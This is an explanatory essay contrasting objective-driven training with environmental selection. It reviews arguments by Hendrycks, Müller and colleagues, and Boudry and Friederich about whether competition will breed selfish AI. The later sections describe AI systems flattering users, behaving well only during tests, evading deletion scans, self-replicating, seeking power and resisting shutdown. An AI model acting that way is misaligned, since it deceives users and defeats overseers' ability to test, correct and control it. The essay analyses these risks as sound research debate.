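# Training for a stated objective and selection by the environment: how the two pressures on AI systems differ and how they reinforce each other

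## Optimising a stated objective and being selected by an environment

Two kinds of process shape the behaviour of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as the language models that answer questions and write code. In one, the makers choose a measure of success and adjust the system's internal numbers until it scores well. In the other, people keep some versions of a system in use and drop others. For example, customers keep one product and cancel another, engineers reuse a prompt that worked, and a cheap model displaces an expensive one. Later systems then inherit whatever features the surviving versions happen to have, whether or not anybody wanted them.

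Explicit optimisation changes a system's parameters or code using a procedure that computes a measure the designers have written down, called the stated objective, and works out how to improve it. In selection by the environment, some variants of a model, prompt, program or design become more common because of their effects in their surroundings, and no one has to state a measure. Biologists call the amount that a variant actually contributes to the next generation its fitness. Fitness differs from a score on a stated objective, so a chatbot can do very well on its makers' tests and find no users.

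### One step of explicit optimisation

A neural network, the type of program underneath current language models, is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts from parameters that give poor results and improves them in small steps, each of this form:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The loss is an error score, so lower is better. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size keeps the change small because the slopes are accurate only near the current parameter values.

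For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 2 and the input is 3, the model outputs 6. If the correct output is 9, the squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. With a step size of 0.01, one update raises w to 2.18, which raises the output to 6.54 and lowers the loss to about 6.05. Further steps move w towards 3.

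Training a large language model uses the same step on billions of parameters. In the first stage, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next piece of a text. In reinforcement learning, usually a later stage, the model attempts tasks and receives scores. The stated objective is then a reward, and the step adjusts the parameters to increase it rather than to reduce a loss. In both stages, the procedure measures one number and changes the parameters of one system.

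### Selection without an objective

Selection can happen without calculus or a designer. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential reproduction), and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While these conditions hold, the population will change. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory and offers two new versions, each for a different use of such a summary.

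The conditions don't require several things that people associate with evolution. Lewontin specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so a resemblance that comes from culture counts as much as one that comes from genes. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The things being selected don't even have to be alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the chemical being present.

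Cockroach bait is a household example. German cockroaches prefer sweet food, so manufacturers mixed insecticide with glucose. *Enormous expansion of the chemosensory gene repertoire in the omnivorous German cockroach* recounts that the insects evolved the expected kinds of resistance to the poison, but also an aversion to the sugar. In averse cockroaches, glucose excites the taste cells that normally respond to bitter substances. This case meets Lewontin's conditions. Some cockroaches tasted glucose as bitter and others as sweet, those that disliked it left the bait alone and lived to breed, and their young inherited the dislike. The manufacturers competently pursued their objective of killing cockroaches, but nobody had set out to produce cockroaches that avoid sugar.

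### Three questions inside one contrast

Training a model in a laboratory to lower a loss differs from the selection of cockroaches in a kitchen in at least three ways: whether anyone has stated the criterion of success, whether the process edits a system's internals or chooses between whole systems, and who controls copying. Knowing one of these does not settle the others.

The distinction between editing and choosing is the least sharp. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a training method that never computes a gradient. The method adds a small random number to every parameter of a network, recomputes the loss, and keeps or discards the whole change. In one version, it keeps every change that lowers the loss, and keeps a change that raises the loss with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. Because it rejects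 only changes that raise the loss, the network tends to move towards lower loss. The paper proves that, in the limit of very small changes, this average movement is gradient descent on the same loss, with random noise added. The effective step size is βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the random changes and β sets how strongly the method rejects changes that raise the loss. The result holds for a single network and does not require a population.

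The proof covers only this simplest scheme, not methods in which populations of networks communicate or mutations alter a network's layout. Still, it shows that blind variation plus a keep-or-drop rule can serve in place of a gradient, provided somebody has written down the loss.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes gradient descent, the Adam optimiser and natural selection in the same form. Change equals a force towards better performance, multiplied by a matrix that rescales it, plus a bias, plus noise. In natural selection the matrix holds the variances and covariances of traits in the population, so selection cannot move a population in a direction in which its members do not vary. Frank derives the law from the Price equation, an accounting identity for changes in an average, and says it is a way of partitioning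 change, not an empirical hypothesis. It does not specify whether the force comes from a designer's loss function or from the environment.

Whether anyone has stated the selection criterion makes a larger difference. Channon and Damper (2000), in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, make this distinction within artificial evolution, in which programmers evolve populations of programs or designs. Most such work uses a written "fitness function" that scores every candidate, and the best scorers reproduce. Despite its name, this function is a stated objective and may have little to do with biological fitness. A few systems have no such function, and candidates persist or vanish depending on how they affect one another and a simulated world. Channon and Damper conclude that artificial selection "can only select for that which is specified". They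 cite an attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten to evolve schooling in simulated fish, which failed, apparently because it is so hard to write a function that captures schooling.

Channon and Damper's conclusion holds partly by definition. They grant that evolution on a written function finds solutions nobody anticipated, but they attribute the surprise to the observer's ignorance and don't count it as emergence. They are still right on the narrower point that a written function rewards what it measures, even when a solution scores well in an unexpected way.

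The best-known system without a written fitness function is Tierra. The biologist Thomas Ray seeded it with one hand-made program that copied itself in a computer's memory, occasionally making errors. Parasites evolved that had lost almost half their code and used a neighbour's copying routine, and then hosts evolved that resisted them. Channon and Damper find this less dramatic than it sounds, because they can reproduce the parasite and the resistant host with two single-bit mutations, but Ray still had not made parasites a goal.

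The process is breeding if people decide which variants to copy, by criteria they choose, and feral evolution if systems reproduce without that control. Researchers dispute which of the two AI faces. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) separates control over variation from control over copying. In its model, AI systems design their own successors and humans have no say in which designs they propose, but humans decide how much computing power each design gets, and so which lineages grow. The variation is also unlike random mutation, because a successor may have little in common with its parent.

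| Process | Has anyone stated the criterion? | Edit or choose? | Who controls copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient training | Yes, as a loss or reward | Edits the parameters of one system | The developers |
| Evolutionary algorithm with a written fitness function | Yes, as the fitness function | Chooses between whole candidates that differ at random | The people who run the algorithm |
| Customers choosing products | No; buyers have reasons of their own | Chooses between whole products | Manufacturers, who make more of what sells |
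| Programs copying themselves unsupervised, as in Tierra | No | Sorts whole programs; faster copiers become more common | The programs, within the limits of the machine |

Real cases blur the distinctions between the rows. Tierra itself deleted the oldest programs when memory filled up, with a bias against those that produced errors, so its copying was never entirely free. A recent experiment with language models sits between the evolutionary algorithm and the market. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of twenty language-model agents that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Agents that went bankrupt left the market, and rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts took their places. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast this with tools such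 as PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which evolve prompts towards a specified fitness function. They argue that nobody specified one in their market.

That seems right, but only up to a point. The experimenters wrote the payment rule and drew each new agent's parent from the five most profitable survivors, so their criterion was explicit. It was still weaker than an objective, because it fixed how much an agent earned for what it did but left open what sort of agent would end up earning it.

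### Information, speed, reach and target

A gradient step provides far more information than a selection step. For a model with a billion parameters, a gradient step yields a billion slopes, while a selection step shows only that one variant persisted and another did not. The keep-or-drop rule that Whitelam and colleagues analysed produces one yes or no per trial, which is at most one bit. By their formulas, the version that discards every change that raises the loss has a useful drift of about 0.4σ per step, however many parameters the network has, where σ is the standard deviation of the random change to each parameter. In a network with a million parameters, the random movement in the same step is about 700σ. The drift eventually matters because, unlike the noise, it keeps its direction from step to step, but this takes a great many trials.

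Geneticists have also tried to measure selection in bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA. J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a new version of a gene through a whole population does not depend on the strength of selection, and Motoo Kimura pointed out that this number equals the information gained. On Kimura's measure, a type that starts at frequency p and takes over the population adds log₂(1/p) bits, so a type that began as one individual in 1,024 adds 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that when only two types are possible, selection can never create more than one bit, whatever the value of p.

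So the units for measuring information are in dispute. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) uses its own measure to prove a general bound on how fast information can build up per generation, and finds the process most efficient when selection on each individual site in the genome is weak. None of these bits convert neatly into slopes of a loss. Slopes from one batch of text are noisy and overlap heavily, so a billion of them contain far fewer than a billion independent facts. The gap between the two processes is probably large, but putting a single number on it would not be justified.

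Speed depends on how long each step takes as well as on how much it achieves. A gradient step takes as long as running the model on a batch of examples and computing the gradient. A selection step takes as long as variants need to show differences in survival or reproduction, which for cockroaches means months. Selection can be fast, though. Spiegelman's RNA doubled in minutes, and Tierra ran through millions of reproduction cycles. Large differences in fitness also act quickly in organisms that breed slowly. Lewontin describes an evening primrose in which one type of pollen outdoes another by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed it, that advantage would cut the inferior gene's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations.

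The two also differ in what they respond to. Explicit optimisation responds only to what the stated objective measures. It may well alter other things about a system, since the same parameters serve many functions, but nothing in the procedure corrects those alterations. Selection responds to anything heritable that affects persistence, whether or not anyone measures it. This can include a system's price, how easily it can be copied, and whether it suits a buyer's taste or whim. But selection will not preserve a trait that makes no difference to which variants last, even if people care deeply about it.

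Selection also has side effects. A change in pest control, for example, altered the courtship of German cockroaches. Males attract females with secretions that contain maltose and related sugars, and *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* describes how females with the glucose aversion find these secretions off-putting. The males' sugar blend has since shifted, which restored their mating success.

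Finally, a loss function stays the same until its designers decide to revise it, as they do between versions of a model, whereas what an environment favours can change without anyone's decision. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, started 48 caged populations with both glucose-averse and ordinary cockroaches and fed them without bait. After six months the ordinary type was significantly more frequent in the cages where all the food contained 20% glucose, and after twelve months it was more frequent than expected on every diet. The aversion that had protected cockroaches from bait became a handicap when there was none. Where the environment consists of other evolving things, what it favours can change without any outside cause. In Tierra, for example, each new parasite changed what a host needed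 in order to survive. Channon and Damper regard this feedback as vital, and as missing from evolution on a written function.

### Darwin's breeders and Alchian's firms

Charles Darwin drew a similar contrast. In what he called methodical selection, a breeder sets out to change a breed towards a standard fixed in advance. He quoted Lord Spencer's advice that anyone starting with cattle or sheep should first decide what shape he wants. In unconscious selection, people keep their most valued animals and dispose of the rest without intending to alter the breed, though Darwin believed this slowly produced great changes. In natural selection, the individuals best suited to their conditions generally survive. Darwin did not separate the three sharply. Unconscious selection blended into methodical selection, and natural selection also acted on farm animals, sometimes against the owner's will.

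Methodical, unconscious and natural selection all act on whole animals. None of them has an equivalent of a gradient step, because no breeder could compute which way to adjust each part of an animal. In methodical selection, people control what gets copied and apply a predetermined standard, while natural selection involves neither. In unconscious selection, people control the copying but have no predetermined standard, so it is harder to classify. It is also the closest of the three to commercial software. A company that retires its less popular chatbots without asking what made them unpopular is selecting in much the same way as Darwin's farmers.

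The economist Armen Alchian applied the argument to markets in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that firms cannot maximise profit in the way textbooks describe when the future is uncertain, because each decision has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit but also risks heavier losses than another, a manager told to maximise profit has no way to choose between them. Alchian therefore set motives aside and looked at results. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were trying to do.

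He imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even if none of the travellers know. If the petrol stations were on another road, the pattern of traffic would change even if every driver kept to the same route. The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital will have lower costs and better odds of survival, so the average firm will still end up using less labour relative to capital.

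Economists often conclude from this that they may model firms as if they maximised profit, even if no firm tries to. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) reads Alchian this way. Alchian's own claim is weaker. A firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits, and it only has to beat its actual competitors, who may all be performing poorly. It may also survive by luck, so its long life is poor evidence that anyone in it had foresight. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

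Alchian did allow for firms that try to improve, by copying visible success and by trial and error. He describes trial and error much like gradient descent. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because the way there may lead down first. Trial and error also requires that one attempt be comparable with the next. In a changing environment attempts aren't comparable, and trial and error becomes a matter of whether the firm survives.

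Alchian named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. The analogy is weakest for heredity. Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads. If a firm prospers by accident, its rivals may not know what to imitate. Software developers rarely have this problem, because they can copy a prompt or a set of trained parameters exactly without knowing why it works.

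## The case that environments will shape AI systems whatever their makers intend

Some researchers reason about AI much as Alchian reasoned about firms. They argue that even if a developer states a sensible objective and trains a model well, competition still determines which models people keep and copy.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own to reach a goal, will probably be selfish. He expects this even if some developers build safe agents, because others would build less scrupulous agents that outcompete the safe ones.

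### How competition loosens control

Hendrycks describes a fictional scenario in which a company gives an AI agent small tasks and has staff check its work. After months without a correction, checking looks like wasted money, so the company stops. It then gives the agent vaguer instructions and more power, such as access to bank accounts or control over hiring. Companies can take each of these steps without being reckless, and those that hold back have higher costs and lose business.

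In his military example, a country's leaders believe that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of them, but that they will certainly lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. If they regard defeat as the end of their country, they may accept the 10% risk. The enemy's leaders face the same choice, so both sides may give up control that neither would have given up without a rival.

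Competition also acts on differences between agents. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would help and nobody would notice. Hendrycks expects agents like the second to do better in general, and companies with weaker designs to copy the stronger ones.

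He then checks whether AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each version resemble the one before. Developers modify old models, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Some systems also spread further than others because more people adopt or imitate them.

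AI clearly meets these conditions, but so do web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. In that case, selection gave people better browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer as it gained a reputation for being slow and insecure, and Microsoft built the browser's successor on the technology underneath Google's Chrome.

Since the conditions guarantee some selection, Hendrycks says the only open question is how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if AI systems change quickly, differ widely and face strong competition. Speed is the most striking difference from animals. He argues that several generations could pass in minutes if AI systems come to design their own successors.

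Hendrycks argues that developers can't simply breed AI systems for good behaviour, because competition largely dictates which traits they select for. He counts choosing a model to stay competitive as natural selection, a definition that already covers nearly all industrial AI development. This stretches the term a long way. It puts a company's choice of a docile model because customers like docility in the same class as a program copying itself without permission, though only the second is cause for alarm.

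### The traits Hendrycks expects to spread

Some of the traits on Hendrycks's list, such as accuracy, efficiency and usefulness, are welcome, and systems that have them will attract more users. But systems that only appear useful will attract users too. People reward answers they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, a system does better by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Training for the stated objective and selection by the market both favour this agreement, since both depend on the same people's judgement.

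He also expects self-preservation. A company might run two AI systems, one that staff can switch off at any time and another so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would halt the business. When the company cuts back, it will drop the first, and later systems will descend from the second. This can happen even if neither system wants to survive. Power-seeking could spread similarly, because an agent with more money and influence can do more of what its owner asked for, and owners adopt agents that get results.

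Safety testing may not remove these traits. Hendrycks points to Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. In a large population of AI agents, a few might behave well only when tested. Developers would discard the agents that misbehaved openly and keep the ones that concealed it, so the test would become part of the environment that selects agents, and the share of concealers would grow.

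Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at others' expense, with or without intention. An AI system that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which takes much of its material from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that they understand less well.

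Nature also contains a great deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would protect people. One is reciprocity, in which individuals help those who can repay them. He thinks it would last only as long as people had something to offer. Another is kin selection, in which helping relatives spreads genes that the helper shares. Biologists summarise it as

r × b > c

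where r is the relatedness of the two individuals, b the benefit to the one who receives help and c the cost to the helper. People and AI systems share almost none of the relevant information, so r is close to zero and almost no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks's text states the inequality backwards, but the correct version supports him.) In group selection, cooperative groups outcompete others. Hendrycks argues that a group of highly capable AI systems would gain nothing by including people. All three mechanisms could make AI systems cooperate with one another, possibly against humans.

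This part of the argument assumes that AI systems already surpass people at nearly everything and no longer depend on them. Until that happens, people own the computers and pay for the electricity, so reciprocity favours systems that serve people.

### Breeders and ecosystems

A more recent version of the argument comes from biology. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They contrast a breeder scenario with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They claim that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

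This claim is narrower than Hendrycks's, because it links the worst behaviour to one kind of selection. The authors consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, but they still don't consider it safe. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but breeding AI systems for intelligence strengthens the ability that has kept people in charge. Breeders also have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

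A bred system could drift towards the ecosystem scenario because selection continues after release. Müller and colleagues point to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and to selection at several stages. A hosting platform decides which models to promote. Users keep some, adapt others and delete the rest. Criminals look for versions that will help them with fraud. Each group selects for its own reasons, and the developer cannot control their choices once the parameters are public. People still do the selecting at every stage, but no single person controls the breeding, and a version that its developer would have discarded can survive because somebody else wants it.

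Variation in AI can also be far less wasteful than in animals. Random mutations mostly do nothing or cause damage, whereas AI developers and AI systems can reuse parts that already work. They can pass on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves, or merge the parameters of two models. Language models can also draw on large libraries of public code. Müller and colleagues compare this reuse to bacteria acquiring drug-resistance genes from other lineages, and to cancers reactivating developmental programs already in the body's genome. Improvements that a system learns while in use can also become heritable, which rarely happens in animals.

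Reuse weakens one reason for thinking that selection must be slow. Each decision to keep or drop a candidate still provides very little information, but it achieves more when the candidates are competent redesigns rather than random changes. According to The Brighter Side of News, systems such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine already write new code, test it and build on what works, though largely in isolated environments under human oversight.

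Containment can select for AI systems that evade it, just as an antibiotic that kills most of an infection leaves the most tolerant bacteria to multiply. Suppose 1,000 unauthorised copies of an AI system are running and 10 have a feature that hides them from a scan. If the scan deletes all the others, the share of copies with the feature rises from 1% to 100%. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes the same process in pests and microbes and notes that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, though it argues that AI is not close to evolving this way. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, Müller and colleagues recommend that human control over AI reproduction be centralised, absolute and complete, a demand explained by the risk that partial control would favour the systems that escape it.

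The analogy depends on the survivors being able to multiply. Ten hidden copies that can't obtain more computing power would be a nuisance, but they could not grow into a resistant population. *Evolvable AI* acknowledged that no known agent could fully replicate itself and that people still maintain the machines on which AI runs. By July 2026, its authors had written a reply citing experiments in which AI systems had replicated without explicit prompting and had exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. They say that evolution did not produce this ability, but that the ability could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

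### What evolved in Tierra

Much of the evidence about ecosystems comes from simulations. Müller and colleagues, like almost everyone who writes about the subject, use Tierra as an example. An earlier attempt, Core World, failed because its programs soon began copying code into one another, until no working self-replicators were left. To prevent this in Tierra, Ray required a program to reserve memory before it could write there. He also ran everything on a simulated computer with its own machine language, so that no program could function outside it. Two fellow researchers had suggested this precaution because escaped programs might have evolved to resist deletion, much as some insects evolved to resist DDT.

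Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Shorter programs copied themselves faster, and the smallest, with 22 instructions, reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware Messenger, a magazine of the university where Ray worked. The parasites had 45 instructions and used the copying routine of a neighbouring program, the host. A parasite calculated its own position and length, and its processor then ran the host's routine, which copied whatever lay at the position it received and so produced another parasite.

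This worked only while hosts were plentiful. Parasites competed with hosts for memory, so as parasites multiplied, hosts became scarce and many parasites failed to find one. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. In some runs, resistant hosts of 79 instructions drove the parasites towards extinction, though parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the resistance. In *circumvention of immunity to parasites*, Ray (1995) tested fifteen variants of the 51-instruction parasite against one immune host. Fourteen could not invade, and the fifteenth settled into a stable cycle with the host.

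Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. Ray (1995), in *hyper-parasites*, traces this to two changes in the code. In an ordinary host, a parasite's processor ran the copying routine and then returned to the parasite's own instructions. In a hyper-parasite, the routine jumped to the host's reproduction loop instead, so the parasite's processor stayed in the host's code. That code then measured the host again and replaced the position and length the processor held with the host's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite.

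Cooperation also evolved. Some hyper-parasites came to depend on their neighbours to reproduce, and cheats then invaded the groups. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* notes that Tierra's programs also began to recombine their code, a primitive form of sex.

The variety in Tierra surprised Ray. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started a different artificial system with one hand-designed replicator, and short parasites arose there too, almost immediately. They add that parasitism in models of early life would cause extinction unless compartments or spatial patterns kept it in check.

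There is good evidence that exploitation can evolve without anyone intending it when programs copy themselves and can use one another's resources. But the parasites in Tierra depended on Ray's choice to let every program run its neighbours' code. Avida, another platform, by contrast keeps each program in protected memory and rewards it for performing logic tasks. Tierra also had no customers, regulators or engineers who could look at a parasite and decline to copy it. Tierra therefore models the ecosystem scenario much better than the software market.

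### From selection to harm

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his argument, also shows what the argument leaves open. It gives the change in the average amount of a trait from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in a variant, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the average difference between a variant and its copies. The first term is the effect of selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. The second term, an average over all variants, is the effect of changes during copying.

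Suppose a market contains 100 AI assistants, 50 of which mislead their customers. If customers rarely notice, the misleading ones might leave 1.2 copies each and the honest ones 0.8, so 60 of the next 100 would be misleading. If customers do notice and cancel, the rates might be reversed, and only 40 of the next 100 would be misleading. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases. They guarantee that the population will change but don't determine the direction.

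Developers can also act through the second term. If customers don't notice but developers retrain a third of the misleading copies to be honest, 60 falls to 40 and the trait declines even though selection favours it.

An argument that selection will make AI systems harmful therefore needs several more premises. Harmful variants must exist and pass on their harmful features. Those features must lead to more copying, even after accounting for lost customers, fines and bans. They must also spread faster than developers remove them between versions. And the resulting systems must be able to do serious damage before people can withdraw them.

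Hendrycks is most persuasive about traits that people can't see when they choose which AI systems to copy. Flattery and behaving well only during tests are examples, because buyers and testers reward them by mistake. He is less persuasive about the agent that breaks the law when it thinks it won't get caught. Such an agent has an advantage only if it judges correctly when nobody will notice, and one mistake could cost its owner more than many small crimes had earned. A cautious company might pay extra for an agent that never takes the risk.

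His historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He argues that competition has already eroded safety, and compares Deep Blue, a chess program whose rules people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and whose reasoning is hard to follow. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they or their customers will tolerate deception.

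The word "selfish" is also ambiguous. If it means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, then selection favours selfishness almost by definition, but nearly every successful product is selfish, including Chrome, so being selfish is little evidence that a system is dangerous. If it means disregard for human interests, the danger is clear, but it no longer follows from Lewontin's conditions that selection will favour it. Hendrycks partly addresses this problem by saying that most evolving things are harmless because they aren't agents, can't exist without people or don't compete strongly with them. In his argument, then, the danger comes from capable agents that no longer need humans, and selection is one way such agents might arise.

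Ramsey and Tao, writing in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026, argue that evolving AI is dangerous, but not because of selfishness. Two of Müller and colleagues' own examples support this view. Cyanobacteria spread successfully and produced oxygen through photosynthesis, which transformed the Earth's atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms, though cyanobacteria had no tendency to attack them. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it alters the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it to spread. If AI systems can do harm in either of these ways, showing that they are cooperative, or less intelligent than people, would not show that they are safe.

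Whether the added premises hold depends heavily on who controls copying, which nobody yet has a good way to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the contrast between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover the whole system in which a model operates, as well as the model's own abilities. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who criticise Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, agree that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger, but doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems while people choose among them.

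## The case that AI systems are bred by people, not selected in the wild

Greyhounds and rats both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but people choose which greyhounds breed and try to stop rats from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems have so far been like the greyhounds. They accept that AI development counts as natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense. But they object that Hendrycks uses the broad sense to show that selection will happen, and then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of selection that nobody guides.

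### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich borrow from Godfrey-Smith the idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Each evolving population has a place in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurate copying is, how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether a small change in design usually makes only a small change in success. Most animals are paradigm cases. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce but don't mutate.

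Hendrycks doesn't say where AI systems would fall in this space. They would probably be some distance from animals, because developers can replace a whole design at once and borrow features from a rival's system, whereas an animal inherits nearly everything from its parents. Boudry and Friederich think this borrowing mixes the lines of descent and so weakens natural selection. That seems doubtful, because bacteria often swap genes, as they note themselves, and bacteria are very good at evolving resistance to drugs.

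Their main argument is about foresight, which can enter at two points. Engineers can roughly predict what a change will do, so variation isn't random. People also choose which variants to keep, and Boudry and Friederich consider this more important. Under blind selection, a trait spreads if it leads to more copies, and a tendency to protect oneself and gather resources does so in almost any environment. When a breeder selects, a trait leads to more copies only if the breeder likes it or fails to notice it. Selfishness then loses its general advantage, even if variation is random.

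The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already applied the framework to human culture, with undirected change that nobody understands at one extreme and deliberate design at the other. He called movement towards design "de-Darwinizing", and Boudry and Friederich expect AI to continue it.

### What breeders favour

Biologists usually define domestication by whether people control a species' reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People kill dogs that attack them, or at least stop them from breeding, and over many generations this control has made most breeds meek and obedient.

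*The Selfish Machine* applies the same test to language models. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4, which did not produce it by competing with other models and copying itself. Developers also try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or power-seeking, which puts those traits at a disadvantage. But breeders can select for dangerous traits too. Some have bred vicious dogs, and an army might likewise breed AI systems for lethality, so Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

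They also deny that market competition has to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. When the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed poor security at Pan Am, the costs helped to bankrupt the airline. Critics of nuclear energy predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards, yet it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced. These cases show that competition does not always weaken safety, but they are less useful for forecasting what will happen with AI. Plane crashes are widely reported and investigators can usually find the cause, while a person who gets subtly bad advice from a chatbot may never find out.

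An AI system that understood how people were choosing among systems might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument is circular. This is a good answer to the claim that selection would create scheming from nothing. It doesn't answer Hendrycks's comparison with emissions tests, in which developers unknowingly keep systems that happen to behave better when tested, because that requires no prior motive. Boudry and Friederich add that the deceit would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

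They concede that feral evolution "could pose a grave danger to human societies" if superintelligent AI systems come to reproduce autonomously, without human supervision, and compete in a truly Darwinian fashion. They would also expect AI systems put through many generations of such competition to develop animal-like agency, and say these systems might aggressively resist being switched off. They don't say that this is happening, but they allow that an accident or a malicious person could start it.

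Boudry and Friederich also don't think that escape alone would subject AI systems to blind selection, because sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own successors. This is consistent with their claim about natural selection but isn't very reassuring, since systems that planned their own evolution might have aims that people don't share.

Farming suggests that control of reproduction is hard to keep permanently. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated organisms return to the wild, notes that although domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, many have gone feral.

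### Drexler on what machine learning selects

In a related argument, the technologist Eric Drexler (2025) says in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive. Training keeps parameter values that lower the loss. Researchers keep architectures that learn efficiently and procedures that reliably produce useful models. No system succeeds at any of these levels by keeping itself running.

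Every ancestor of a living animal survived long enough to reproduce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how this history gives animals drives. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry that would otherwise have killed it. Heylighen argues that language models have no such drives and take their goals from users' prompts.

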